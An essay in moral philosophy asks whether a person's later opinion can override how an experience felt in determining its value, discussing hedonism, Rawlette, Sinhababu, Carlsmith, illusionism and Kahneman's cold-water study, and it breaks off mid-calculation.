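# Can Opinion Override Felt Experience in Judging What Is Good?

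## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Philosophers of well-being ask what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. The answer might depend on how that person's experiences feel or on what the person thinks of them. Often the two agree, but suppose a woman spends an evening watching a television series. She laughs, she is comfortable, and she does not wish she were somewhere else. The next morning she decides that the evening was worthless, although she clearly remembers enjoying it.

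The *phenomenal character* of the evening is what it was like for her. One part of phenomenal character is *valence*, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience, and on Tuesday the valence was positive. On Wednesday she forms an *opinion*, a considered judgement that something is good or bad, as distinct from a feeling of pleasure or displeasure. The question is whether such an opinion can override the feeling, so that an evening that felt good was not good after all.

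The American Time Use Survey has collected answers of both sorts. According to What Works Wellbeing's *Pleasure and purpose ratings by age* (2024), about 13,000 people in the 2010 survey kept a diary of the previous day. They rated their activities from 0 to 6, once for how happy they had been and once for how meaningful they considered what they were doing. In FlowingData's *Where We Find Meaning in the Everyday*, a chart of the survey's meaning ratings, caring for others and spending time with them rank highest, work is around the middle, and relaxing and leisure, a category that includes television, ranks last. The ranking shows that people readily judge an activity by a standard other than how happy it made them. It does not show how much they enjoyed their leisure, and giving an activity a low score for meaning is milder than calling it worthless.

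### Three opinions that are easy to confuse

The woman's remark, "It was a good evening," could express an opinion about how the evening felt, about whether feeling that way was good, or about whether a life with many such evenings is a good life. This ambiguity is one reason people switch between these meanings.

Opinions about how an experience felt can be wrong. Kahneman and Riis (2005), in *Living, and Thinking about It*, contrast the questions "Does this hurt?" and "How was your vacation?". To answer the second, a person has to recall their feelings accurately and then combine feelings from many days into one assessment. Both steps are prone to error, so Kahneman and Riis start from the premise that such answers are "less authoritative than reports of current feelings".

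Reports of current feelings may also be wrong. Someone who has lived with a whining refrigerator for a long time may no longer hear it, yet feel sudden relief when the noise stops. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Ben Bramble think that the whine was unpleasant for her all along and that she failed to notice. Fred Feldman, another philosopher, replies that nobody can have an experience without being aware of it. If Haybron and Bramble are right, a person can sincerely say that nothing is bothering her and be mistaken.

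An opinion about whether a feeling was good may concern either of two kinds of value. The *intrinsic value* of a thing is the value it has in itself, apart from what it leads to. *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, by the philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, uses a piece of cake as an example. The cake is good because of the pleasure it gives the people who eat it, perhaps minus the harm it does to their health, so its goodness depends on something outside it. The pleasure, on her account, is good as an end in itself. A thing's *all-things-considered value* is the value it has once its effects and everything else relevant are counted, and this can be higher or lower than its intrinsic value. For example, the pain of a dog bite is bad in itself but may teach a child to keep away from strange dogs, while an enjoyable evening may ruin the next day.

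This distinction probably resolves many apparent conflicts between feeling and opinion. If the woman means that she stayed up too late and slept badly, she is judging the enjoyment all things considered, and she can still agree that it was good in itself. The difficult case is when she has considered the effects, regrets none of them, and still thinks the enjoyment was worth nothing.

An opinion about one's whole life takes in much more than any one feeling. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) describes life satisfaction theories as requiring a cognitive judgement of how well one's life is going. Social scientists usually treat that judgement as one component of "subjective well-being", alongside feelings and purpose. *Living, and Thinking about It* treats the question "How satisfied are you with your life as a whole?" as even more remote from actual experience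 than "How happy are you these days?", which already requires people to retrieve, integrate and evaluate memories.

People also have opinions about states of the world. The philosopher W. D. Ross compared two worlds with equal amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous have the pleasure and the vicious have the pain; in the second, the reverse is true. Ross thought the first world was better. No one in either world feels that difference, since it lies in how the feelings match people's characters.

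A feeling could therefore have authority over one of these opinions and not over another. How the evening felt obviously settles whether the woman's memory of the feeling is correct. The dispute is over whether it also settles that the enjoyment was good. Someone who thinks it does still needs further premises to judge a life or a world, such as a way of adding up moments and a decision about whether anything besides feelings belongs in the total. This limits what psychological findings can prove. A study can show that people misremember how a pain felt without showing whether they are right about how much pain matters.

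### The phenomenal view, the attitude view and hedonism

On the *phenomenal view*, an experience is good or bad in itself because of how it feels, whatever anyone thinks of it. On the *attitude view*, an experience is good or bad for a person because of their attitude to it, such as liking, wanting or approving.

A defender of the phenomenal view will say that Tuesday's enjoyment was good in itself and that the woman is mistaken if she denies it. Rawlette goes further and argues that feeling good is what "intrinsically good" means. The attitude view does not settle the case by itself, because she liked the evening on Tuesday and disapproved of it on Wednesday. An attitude theorist who counts liking at the time will call the evening good, while one who counts approval on reflection will not.

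A related dispute is about what pleasure is, rather than what makes it good. Some philosophers think pleasantness is a felt quality, while others think an attitude turns a sensation into a pleasure. Feldman counts the taste of salted peanuts as a sensory pleasure when the eater is pleased to be having it. Chris Heathwood counts it as one when the eater, while tasting it, believes that she has the sensation and desires to have it. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, denies that pleasure and pain are two distinctive kinds of experience.

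Feldman supports his side with the example of a man on a beach who enjoys both the smell of the salt air and the warmth of the sun. The two sensations have nothing in common, so it is hard to find one feeling that makes both pleasures. Eden Lin answers that each pleasure has two parts, a sensation and a pleasantness, and that the pleasantness feels the same in both. The phenomenal view depends on some answer of this kind, because if being pleasant consists in being liked, then "good because pleasant" already means "good because of an attitude".

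*Hedonism* adds to the phenomenal view the claim that only pleasant experience is good in itself and only unpleasant experience is bad in itself. Suppose the woman says that she should have practised the piano on Tuesday because musical skill is worth having for its own sake. This contradicts hedonism but not the phenomenal view, which allows for other goods. She can still add that the television was good in itself too, as far as it went. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that an argument from the felt character of pleasure can show at most that pleasure is sufficient for value, not that pleasure alone has value.

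An objection can therefore refute hedonism without refuting the phenomenal view. If Ross is right about his two worlds, something besides the quantity of pleasure and pain affects how good a world is, but every pleasure in both worlds may still be good. To challenge the phenomenal view, a critic needs a pleasure that has no value in itself. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano thought he had found such cases in pleasure taken in something bad.

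The woman on Wednesday may not be appealing to her own attitudes either. Parfit sorts theories of what is best for someone into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, it is what would make the person's life happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is what would best fulfil the person's desires. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The woman's remark about the piano sounds like an objective list opinion. She thinks the evening lacked something worth having, and she would probably say this was true even while she was too comfortable to care.

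### Four types of subjective welfare

"Attitude" is too broad a term to be useful unless we separate its meanings. *Types of subjective welfare* (MichaelStJules, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes four things people might mean when they say that welfare depends on a person's own perspective. All four are present in the television evening.

| Type | What it consists in | Example | In the woman's case |
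|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic states | Feeling good or feeling bad | The pain of an injury, or joy at an achievement | She enjoys the series |
| Felt desires | Desires that a person feels, as attraction or aversion | Hunger or a craving; fear or disgust | She feels the pull of the next episode |
| Belief-like preferences | Judgements that something is good, bad, better or worse | Judging a 10% chance of dying tomorrow better than a lifetime of severe chronic pain | She judges the evening worthless |
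| Choice-based preferences | What a person chooses or would choose | Taking the apple when there is also an orange | She puts the series on again on Wednesday night |

Here, opinions and satisfaction with one's life as a whole both count as belief-like preferences. A felt desire is different because a person can crave something without judging it good, and a craving's strength comes partly from how it holds attention.

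The types can occur separately, as addiction shows. An addict may intensely desire a drug, believe it would be better to stop, and no longer get much pleasure from it. Conversely, some people who have lost motivation no longer feel drawn to things they would still enjoy. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates "wanting" from "liking" on experimental grounds, and distinguishes both from desires that rest on a judgement. But the types may not always be separable. Adam Shriver argues that in physical pain, in both humans and rats, the unpleasantness and the desire to be rid of it do not occur separately.

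The choice between types affects how we judge whole lives as well as evenings. MichaelStJules borrows a case from Parfit's book in which someone injects you with an addictive drug. You wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you always have one to hand. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, although the desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour. If satisfying a strong desire is good for you, and the value adds up day by day, the drug has improved your life enormously. But many people would judge the life with the drug to be worse. To respect that judgement, an attitude theorist has to rank an opinion about the whole life above thousands of satisfied desires within it.

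On MichaelStJules's account, feelings, felt desires and belief-like preferences all plausibly matter in themselves, while choices seem to matter little except as results of the other three. But there is no obvious way to weigh those three against each other. If Tuesday's enjoyment and Wednesday's disapproval both count, we still have to decide how much of one offsets how much of the other.

### The experiencing subject and the evaluator

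Two more terms describe the woman's roles in this case. The *experiencing subject* is the person considered only as having the experiences. The *evaluator* is the person considered as judging what is good, and she may judge wrongly. On the sofa she is an experiencing subject and hardly an evaluator. On Wednesday she is both, because judging the evening also feels like something. If her regret is unpleasant, a defender of the phenomenal view will count that unpleasantness as bad in itself. But it occurs on Wednesday and does not reduce the value of Tuesday's enjoyment.

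On the phenomenal view, the conflict arises because the experiencing subject had a good time and the evaluator is mistaken about its value. Rawlette holds that the intrinsic value of a state of affairs depends on the feelings it contains, which may differ from the feelings people have when they only think about it. If so, the woman's distaste on looking back reflects how it feels to look back rather than how good the original experience was.

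This case is difficult because the subject and the evaluator are the same woman. Someone might misjudge a stranger's evening because she did not feel it, but this woman felt her own evening and remembers it. If the phenomenal view is correct, the goodness of the evening was part of what she felt, so it is hard to say what she could have missed.

Some philosophers who deny that value is real explain judgements of value as projection. On their account, people react with feeling to something outside them and mistake their reaction for a property of the thing. The philosopher Leonard Katz (2008) asks how this error could arise when what a person seems to perceive is her own pleasure and its goodness. If it could not, the woman was not mistaken on Tuesday when her enjoyment seemed good to her. Yet on Wednesday she sincerely denies that it was good, without having forgotten how it felt or overlooked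 any of its effects.

Attitude theorists have the opposite difficulty. If a person's considered approval is what makes an experience good for her, then her considered disapproval cannot be wrong, because it creates the fact she thinks she is reporting. An attitude theorist can make error possible again by saying that a different attitude determines the experience's value, such as her liking at the time or the opinion she would hold if she knew more. But her liking on Tuesday and her disapproval on Wednesday are equally hers, so the theorist must then explain why one of them should determine what the evening was worth.

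## The argument that a good feeling is goodness itself

If the phenomenal view is right, the woman's enjoyment on Tuesday was good in itself, and nothing she concluded on Wednesday could change that. Rawlette supports the view with a thought experiment that first appears in her doctoral dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (2008), which she wrote under her earlier name, Hewitt.

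A scientist is listing every quality that human experience contains. She writes down what it is like to experience colours, sounds and smells. Two qualities remain that she cannot work out how to describe. Eventually she realises that the only accurate word for one is "good" and for the other, "bad".

The scientist's task is purely descriptive, yet she has to mention value to finish it. Rawlette concludes that these two qualities are descriptive and evaluative at once. Many philosophers think nothing can be both, often citing David Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is". Rawlette agrees that nobody can infer a statement about value from statements that are not about value. But on her account, the scientist finds the feeling's goodness among the things she is describing, rather than inferring it.

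Rawlette also claims that all pleasant experiences share this one quality, from the taste of food to the sense that life is meaningful. She says peacefulness without it would be boredom. Her scientific evidence is indirect. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp found that grief and loneliness share some of the neural pathways that make physical pain distressing. The physiologist Michel Cabanac found that people can rate bodily and mental pleasures on a single scale, and that their later choices tend to produce the highest total on that scale. Cabanac's finding is weaker support than it may look, because people can compare things that have little in common, as shoppers do when they put a price on both bread and concert tickets.

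The next part of the argument concerns where the concept of goodness comes from. People get the concept of redness, as a quality of experience, by seeing red, and Rawlette thinks they get the concept of intrinsic goodness by feeling pleasure. Someone who had never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant might still pursue some things and avoid others, but would not understand what it means for something to be worth pursuing. In *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, the philosopher Neil Sinhababu finds a similar idea in the eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson, who held that pleasure gives us our first idea of natural good.

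If the felt quality supplies the content of the concept, then calling an experience intrinsically good means saying that it has that quality. Pleasantness and intrinsic goodness are then the same property, and "pleasure is intrinsically good" is true by definition. Philosophers call such truths *analytic*, so Rawlette calls her view *analytic hedonism*. As Hewitt puts it, "The feeling is goodness," rather than evidence of some further goodness.

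On this view, an opinion can change the intrinsic value of an experience only by changing how the experience feels. Suppose two people see a couple out with their many children. One approves of large families and feels pleasure, while the other disapproves and feels displeasure. Their opinions determine which feeling each of them has, but the pleasant feeling is good and the unpleasant one is bad, whatever either of them thinks about feelings. Similarly, had the woman disapproved of television on Tuesday night, she might have enjoyed it less, and the evening would then have been less good, but her disapproval on Wednesday came too late to change how Tuesday evening felt.

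The scientist's difficulty in the thought experiment may come only from her vocabulary. Perhaps "good" in "feels good" just names a feeling, as "sharp" names a kind of taste, and does not mean that the feeling is worth having. Rawlette anticipates this objection and replies that she deliberately merges the two senses. She thinks people use one word for both because the concept of moral goodness grew out of the feeling. That may be correct, but it is a hypothesis about how people acquire a concept, and the scientist's inventory illustrates it without proving it.

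The philosopher Simon Blackburn gives a different reason for keeping description and value apart. He argues that a culture could perceive some quality perfectly and ignore it, but that nobody can recognise something as good and be entirely unmoved. Rawlette answers that pleasantness and unpleasantness are exceptions among felt qualities, because people who feel them seem consistently to want the experience to continue or to stop, even if a stronger motive often overrides that desire. She offers this as a plausible empirical claim and does not try to prove that it always holds. The claim weakens Blackburn's objection, but it also allows attitude theorists to reply that the wanting is what makes the experience good.

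### Moore's open question

Rawlette's definition conflicts with one of the best-known arguments in twentieth-century ethics. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore says that "good" is a simple notion, like "yellow", and that nobody can explain either one to a person who does not already know it.

Moore argues that any proposed definition of "good" leaves a question open. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains, if "good" meant "pleasure", then "Pleasure is good" would mean only "Pleasure is pleasure". But someone who says that pleasure is good means to tell us something, and others can sensibly wonder whether it is true, because the meaning of "good" does not settle the matter. Henry Sidgwick had already used this argument in passing against Jeremy Bentham and Herbert Spencer, and Moore made it central.

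Allan Gibbard's more recent version uses two imaginary philosophers, Désiré, who believes that "good" means "desired", and Hedda, who believes that pleasure is the only good thing. When Désiré says, "Not only pleasure is good," he seems to contradict Hedda. But by his definition, he has said only that people desire things besides pleasure, and Hedda can agree with that. Since they do disagree, "good" cannot mean "desired". Gibbard tests a proposed definition by denying it and seeing whether the result makes sense. If "good" meant "pleasant", then "Not all that is pleasant is good" would be as incoherent as "Not all that is pleasant is pleasant", but it seems coherent.

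Rawlette accepts the test and denies that her definition fails it. She equates pleasantness only with intrinsic goodness, and the word "good" has several other uses, so people can call a pleasure bad without denying that the feeling is good in itself. Someone who says that a cough medicine's pleasant taste is not good may mean that it could lead a child to drink a dangerous amount. An ascetic who calls all pleasure bad may mean that something always outweighs it. People may also condemn a pleasure because it reveals a bad character, as when someone enjoys causing pain.

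She adds that the word "pleasure" evokes other feelings. One person thinks of an afternoon in a café with a book, while another thinks of a priest who warned against sensual delights. The second person may feel uneasy and mistake the unease for a property of pleasure. Similarly, the woman's regret on Wednesday could affect her judgement of an evening she remembers accurately.

To remove these distractions, Rawlette proposes her own sentence: "All experiences with the phenomenal quality of pleasantness are intrinsically, unqualifiedly bad." She expects readers to sense that it is incoherent. Gibbard could answer that it is merely crazy, as he says of a man, invented by Philippa Foot, who thinks clasping one's hands is good and has no further reason for thinking so. In Gibbard's view, the man has bizarre values but is not confused about what "good" means. Rawlette replies that if someone told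 us pain was good in itself and without qualification, we would be unsure what he meant by "good", not just puzzled by his choices.

Even if she is right about that sentence, it is the wrong one to test, because a person can deny that pleasure is intrinsically good without saying that it is bad. They can think it has no intrinsic value, as the woman does when she says that her enjoyment was worth nothing. Her claim sounds mistaken to many people, but it is much easier to understand than the claim that all pleasure is thoroughly bad. Rawlette says in her later essay that someone who sees no sense in which pleasure is intrinsically good must be talking about a different feeling, but the woman seems to be talking about the feeling she had on the sofa.

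Rawlette can still insist that the woman's claim only appears coherent, since people often fail to notice contradictions in what they say. But then the apparent incoherence of Rawlette's own test sentence is not decisive either, so it supports her view less than she wants. The open question argument has the same limitation, because concepts can have definitions that aren't obvious, as the philosopher David Lewis pointed out. Moore later admitted that his supposed proofs were fallacious. His argument probably leaves analytic hedonism possible but in need of independent support.

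### Sinhababu's argument from reliability

Another way to defend the phenomenal view is to give up the definition and treat the goodness of pleasure as a discovery, just as chemists discovered that water is H2O without analysing the word "water". Sinhababu argues in *The epistemic argument for hedonism* that we can discover the goodness of pleasure by looking at our experience, and that we have no comparable way of discovering any other value.

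He begins with an argument that seems to destroy all moral knowledge. In condensed form, its premises are:

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is wrong.
2. People disagree very widely about morality, so moral error is widespread.
3. Where error about a subject is widespread, people should keep only those beliefs about it that come from a reliable process.
4. Where moral error is widespread, no process for forming moral beliefs is reliable.

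It follows that people should give up all their moral beliefs. Sinhababu accepts everything here except the fourth premise, which he thinks has exactly one exception.

The premise that one side must be wrong depends on the assumption that moral facts are objective. Sinhababu acknowledges this assumption and does not argue against philosophers who deny it. An attitude theorist could reject the premise, at least about what is good for a particular person, because different things might be good for people with different attitudes.

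Sinhababu uses history to show the extent of moral disagreement. At the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women, partly for having slept with his mother's suitors, and in the poem this is a minor event on the way to a happy ending. Societies have also approved of slavery and genocide. Sinhababu thinks that moral beliefs often lead people to false factual beliefs, which is his answer to the objection that people in the past shared our basic values but were wrong about the facts. For example, a man who already believes that men should rule over women will readily believe that women are less rational.

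Sinhababu argues that other people's moral errors are evidence about our own beliefs because we are the same kind of creature. A person who has never seen her appendix can infer that she has one because other humans do. In the same way, she can infer that her moral beliefs are prone to error. She may keep a moral belief only if it came from an unusually trustworthy source, and he thinks the usual sources are not trustworthy enough. Moral intuition produced most of the conflicting beliefs. *Reflective equilibrium*, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together, starts from those beliefs.

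The exception is *phenomenal introspection*, in which a person attends to an experience and notices what it is like. Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* (2023), builds the positive half of the argument around it:

1. The reliability of a process is the probability that the beliefs it produces are true. If 954 of the 1,000 beliefs a process has produced are true, we should give the next one a probability of 95.4%, unless we know something more about it.
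2. Phenomenal introspection is reliable when it produces the belief that pleasure is good.
3. No other process is independently reliable about morality. A process is *independently reliable* if it can produce true moral beliefs without relying on earlier ones, as trusting another person's moral advice does.

He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing. He then argues from simplicity that pleasure and goodness are the same thing, just as scientists identify water with H2O instead of treating them as two substances that always occur together.

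The argument depends almost entirely on its premise about introspection, which Sinhababu explains by comparing pleasure with the look of a lemon. Someone who attends to her experience of lemon yellow can tell that it is bright, and he says that someone who attends to an experience of pleasure can likewise tell that it is good. Both beliefs are only about the experience, so they would be true even if she were dreaming. On his view, it would be a mistake to deny that her pleasure was good, just as it would be to deny that her experience of yellow was bright. Sinhababu reports that when he occasionally doubts whether pleasure is really good, he eats or drinks something pleasant, considers the experience, and becomes convinced again.

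The comparison also suggests how a person can reason from the goodness of her own pleasure to the goodness of other people's. She cannot introspect on anyone else's experience of yellow, but if someone else has exactly the same experience as she does, it must be bright too. By the same reasoning, if her pleasure is good, another person's must be good too. This answers a common objection that introspection could support only egoism.

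Sinhababu looks for a process besides introspection to explain why anyone judges pleasure to be bad. Someone who feels disgust or guilt about sex may come to believe that sexual pleasure is bad, because the disgust or guilt influences the belief more than introspection does. He could say the same about the woman who watched television. Her enjoyment is over by Wednesday, so she is remembering it rather than introspecting on it. She is also feeling regret, which is one of the unreliable emotional sources of moral belief.

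This explanation would be more convincing if there were an independent way to tell which process produced a belief. When Sinhababu tastes something pleasant and concludes that pleasure is good, he may be noticing a quality of the experience, or he may be enjoying the experience and approving of it. In the second case, his conclusion comes from the same kind of emotional response as the woman's. He cannot identify the process as introspection because it led him to believe that pleasure is good, since the dispute is about whether introspection leads to that belief.

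Extending introspection's record from brightness to goodness raises a similar problem. Sinhababu compares this step to Galileo's decision to point a telescope at the sky. The telescope had proved accurate about distant things on Earth, so it was reasonable to trust it about the moons of Jupiter, which are also distant objects that reflect light. Introspection has a good record on how experiences feel, but this supports trusting it about goodness only if goodness is part of how an experience feels. The argument from reliability therefore needs something like Rawlette's central claim and cannot replace it.

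### Carlsmith's dilemma

In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that attending to pleasure cannot show what these arguments need it to show, however well people know their own experiences. He grants that pleasure has a distinctive feel and that people have *direct acquaintance* with it, a kind of access in which how the feeling seems cannot differ from how it is. He then asks what sort of property goodness is.

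If goodness is something beyond the natural world, then acquaintance with pleasure is only acquaintance with something natural. Carlsmith uses "natural" broadly, to cover whatever a complete description of the world would include, and he counts feelings as natural even if they are not physical. The goodness that supposedly accompanies pleasure is a further property, which on standard versions of this theory has no effects. If eating bricks had this property and pleasure did not, everyone would still feel and believe exactly what they do now. Our belief that pleasure is good would therefore not depend on whether pleasure is good.

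Carlsmith imagines how a nihilist, someone who thinks nothing is good or bad, would respond to this argument. She agrees that pleasure feels good and that nobody is wrong about how it feels. She still denies that pleasure is good, because she was only describing it when she agreed that it "feels good."

A defender could say that we are acquainted with the feeling's non-natural goodness as well as the feeling itself. Carlsmith replies that this is a new and much bolder claim, and that it lacks the intuitive appeal of "I know what my own experience is like." It also removes the advantage that pleasure was supposed to have, because if the mind has a special power to detect non-natural value, people who believe in other values can claim to use that power too.

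If goodness is a natural property, the problem of access disappears, because people detect natural properties all the time. But they still need to know which natural property goodness is, and they cannot learn that from acquaintance with pleasure. Carlsmith illustrates this with a man called Wendell, who thinks that the pleasure of his hot bath is good and also that it was wrong of someone to override his neighbour's firm refusal of a more pleasant life. A hedonist tells Wendell to trust only the belief about the bath, because he is directly acquainted with the goodness of that pleasure. When Wendell asks how he knows this, the hedonist says that goodness is pleasantness by definition. But then Wendell has learned only that he is acquainted with the pleasantness of pleasure, which he knew already. The hedonist's argument depends entirely on the definition, and Wendell has no direct acquaintance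 with the truth of a definition.

Rawlette's best reply is to reject Carlsmith's framing of the choice. He treats feelings as purely descriptive and then asks how value gets added to them. She holds that pleasantness is a natural property that is already evaluative, so nothing needs adding. She also doesn't rely on introspection alone. Hewitt's dissertation argues that a satisfactory theory of objective value should explain what our concept of goodness contains, what makes things fit that concept, how we can know which things do, and why we so often get it wrong. If analytic hedonism explains all of this better than its rivals, that is a reason to believe it. Carlsmith acknowledges that Rawlette may not be attempting what he criticises.

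This reply answers the charge that Rawlette relies too heavily on acquaintance, but it makes her case less secure than a report of one's own experience. Her case now depends on comparing whole theories, and a critic may count it against analytic hedonism that it makes so many people's value judgements false. Carlsmith also suspects that the remaining dispute is verbal, because the nihilist and the analytic hedonist agree about every feeling that exists and differ only over whether to call some of them "good". If so, the woman could accept Rawlette's use of the word and still ask why she should care about having more evenings like Tuesday's. Rawlette would say that anyone who attends to the feeling already has an answer.

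The dilemma threatens Sinhababu differently, because he thinks that goodness turns out to be pleasure, as water turned out to be H2O, and not that "good" means "pleasant". He concedes that if two things are identical in this way, a person can know that one is present without being in a position to know that the other is. People recognised water for thousands of years without knowing that it was H2O. Similarly, someone could introspect on pleasure without knowing that she had found goodness.

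To close the gap, Sinhababu offers a second argument, the *Universality Argument*. In his 2023 version, something is good if it should please every possible being that has moral feelings. Feelings such as hope represent the world, as sight does, so saying that something "should" please someone means that pleasure would represent it accurately. He then argues that accuracy is sameness. A picture is accurate if it looks like its subject, and empathy is accurate if one person feels what the other feels. Only pleasure matches everyone's pleasure, so pleasure is what should please everyone, and therefore pleasure is goodness.

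This at least answers Carlsmith's question of which natural property goodness is, but the claim about sameness is hard to accept. Pictures and empathy work by resemblance, while many other accurate representations do not. The word "rain" is nothing like rain, and fear of a snake can be entirely appropriate without resembling the snake. Sinhababu chooses resemblance because other accounts would make different things good for different beings, and he holds that morality must be universal. Anyone who doubts that requirement, as many attitude theorists do, has little reason to accept his account of accuracy.

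### Two readings of "pleasure is good"

Lukas Gloor, who does not believe in objective moral truths, asks what introspection could show. He distinguishes two readings of "pleasure is good". On the weak reading, other things being equal, there is never anything wrong with pleasure, and people often come to want it. Almost everybody agrees with this. On the strong reading, other things being equal, people ought to pursue as much pleasure as they can. Gloor takes the strong reading to imply that it is a mistake not to value every pleasure, that no state of mind without pleasure is desirable in itself, and that more pleasure is always better than less.

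He says introspection can support the weak reading but not the strong one, because attending to a feeling cannot reveal how to treat pleasure in every part of life. He suspects that hedonists have strong intuitions about pleasure and mistake them for features of the pleasure itself. He uses himself as a counterexample. If only his own life were at stake, he would prefer a short, easy life to millions of happy years that he first had to work very hard for. He works hard for other people and for relationships that mean something to him. He does not think he is missing anything about how pleasure feels.

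One reply to Gloor's argument was that this example begs the question. A hedonist will say that Gloor is wrong about what is worth pursuing, and may add that evolution explains why people care about things other than pleasure. Gloor answered that telling others they are mistaken about what they value is a strong claim, and that he had yet to see a convincing description of the mistake. Both points seem fair. Gloor's preference does not refute hedonism, but hedonists who think he is mistaken should explain how. Rawlette's explanation, that people confuse pleasure with what they associate with it, does not obviously fit someone who has no objection to pleasure and just declines to maximise it.

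Another defender argued that Gloor misses the central claim of Rawlette's theory, which is that value just is pleasure, in the way that water just is H2O. She does not start with a separate idea of value and then claim that pleasure has it. On this view, people with no evaluative language would have to invent one to describe pleasure and pain. Gloor found this much more persuasive than his own attempt to put the view in its strongest form. He still maintained that the sense in which pleasure feels good differs from the sense in which hedonists say it is good, and that they read the second into the first without justification.

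Some defenders turn to suffering, where Gloor's distinction is harder to apply. One of them asked him to imagine machines that produce unbearable torture for as long as possible. A world with as many creatures as possible in such machines seems about as bad as a world can be, even if the victims cannot form preferences or plans. It would be strange to call their suffering merely objectionable and often unwanted. The example is strong evidence that some feelings are bad whatever anyone thinks of them. It does not show that nothing else is bad, and it supports a matching claim about pleasure only if good and bad feelings are symmetrical, which one participant in the discussion questioned.

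Gloor's strong reading also combines claims that a person could accept separately. On the phenomenal view, every pleasant experience is good in itself to some extent. This is a stronger claim than his weak reading, on which pleasure is merely unobjectionable and popular. But the phenomenal view does not require anyone to maximise pleasure and, unlike hedonism, it allows for other goods. A person who turns down millions of happy years could accept it and say that the years would have been good but that she had better reasons to do something else. Gloor's objection is therefore much more damaging to hedonism than to the phenomenal view. His challenge to the phenomenal view is to explain how introspection gets a person from "this feels good" to "this is worth something", and Carlsmith asks the same question.

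### If phenomenal character is an illusion

All the arguments so far assume that experiences have a phenomenal character that introspection can find. *Illusionism* is the view that phenomenal character, as people usually conceive it, does not exist. According to illusionists, the brain tracks its own states and misrepresents them as having private inner qualities, such as the redness of red or the awfulness of pain. This misrepresentation may be irresistible, just as the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look unequal even to someone who has just measured them.

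Illusionists accept that people are in pain. Someone who burns her hand pulls it away, cannot think about anything else, and remembers to be careful next time. All of this is real on their view. They deny that the pain has an additional quality that makes it feel the way it does.

If illusionists are right, Rawlette's scientist has listed how her brain represents its states and mistaken this for a list of qualities those states have. None of the listed qualities would exist, including the two she calls "good" and "bad", and neither would intrinsic goodness if it is identical with one of them. Sinhababu's claim that introspection is reliable would also be in doubt. He considers it bizarre to doubt what one's own experiences are like, and points out that even Eric Schwitzgebel, a leading sceptic about introspection, concedes that people can tell when they are in serious pain. But an illusionist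 can agree that people know *when* they are in pain and still think they are wrong about what kind of thing pain is, so their success in noticing pain is no evidence against illusionism.

Illusionism may also explain why pleasure seems good in itself. Perhaps evolution gave people strong tendencies to seek some states and avoid others, and when people notice these tendencies in themselves, they mistake them for a property of the states. A defender of hedonism can answer that this explains the belief without refuting it, and that a hedonist can regard pleasure as a process in the brain. This answer is correct, but a hedonist who gives it gives up the claim that introspection shows the value of pleasure directly.

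Philosophers disagree about how much of ethics would have to change. Dung (2022), in *Does illusionism imply skepticism of animal consciousness?*, argues that if illusionism is true, phenomenal consciousness was never what gave anything intrinsic value. Its absence would then have no ethical consequences, and people could go on caring about animals for whatever reason was right all along. Kammerer (2022), in *Ethics without sentience*, starts from a weaker assumption and reaches a more unsettling conclusion. He argues that if materialism is true, phenomenal consciousness probably has no special importance for value, and we should move towards an ethics that is not based on it. Dung has since defended the importance of sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain, against this argument. Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, replies that the problem remains.

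A version of the phenomenal view could survive illusionism by redefining pleasantness in terms of what pleasant states do. While the woman watched her series, her brain was in a state that kept her attention on the screen, relaxed her, and made her want to continue. A defender could say that being in such a state is good in itself, whatever she thinks of it afterwards. Her considered judgement on Wednesday is a different state, so feeling and opinion could still conflict, and the defender could still side with feeling. But the defender could no longer say that she was directly aware of the evening's goodness while enjoying it. And because making her want to continue is part of what the state does, an attitude theorist could reasonably claim that her desire on Tuesday was what made the evening good for her.

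## Cold water and colonoscopy, where memory contradicts what was felt

The woman who dismissed her evening of television remembered it accurately, so she and a defender of the phenomenal view could disagree only about its value. People often remember pain less accurately, and their opinion of a painful experience may then conflict with what they felt because they misremember it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied such conflicts for about twenty years, and in his best-known experiment most participants chose more pain over less.

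Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students hold a hand in cold water twice, a few minutes apart. In the short trial, each man kept one hand in moderately painful 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while a hidden pump warmed the water to about 15 °C. Some men had the short trial first and others the long one. The men used a dial to report their discomfort moment by moment on a scale from 0 to 14. Most of them found the extra 30 seconds less painful but still clearly unpleasant.

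The men expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long trial, although the short one would have caused them less pain. Of the 21 men whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points at the end of the long trial, 17 chose to repeat it, compared with 5 of the 11 whose discomfort had fallen little or not at all. Using the dial might have drawn the men's attention to the ending, so the researchers repeated the experiment without it, and 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial.

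### Two ways of scoring the same pain

One way to compare the trials is to add up the discomfort over time. If *u*(*t*) is the discomfort at time *t*, the total for a trial lasting *T* seconds is the integral of *u*(*t*) from 0 to *T*, or the area under the curve the man traced with his dial.

At 60 seconds the average rating was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, so the first minute felt practically the same in both. Over the last 30 seconds of the long trial, the rating fell by an average of 2.65 points, to about 5.7. If it fell steadily, it averaged about 7.0, and the extra 30 seconds added about 210 point-seconds of discomfort (7.0 × 30), equivalent to one point of discomfort for three and a half minutes.

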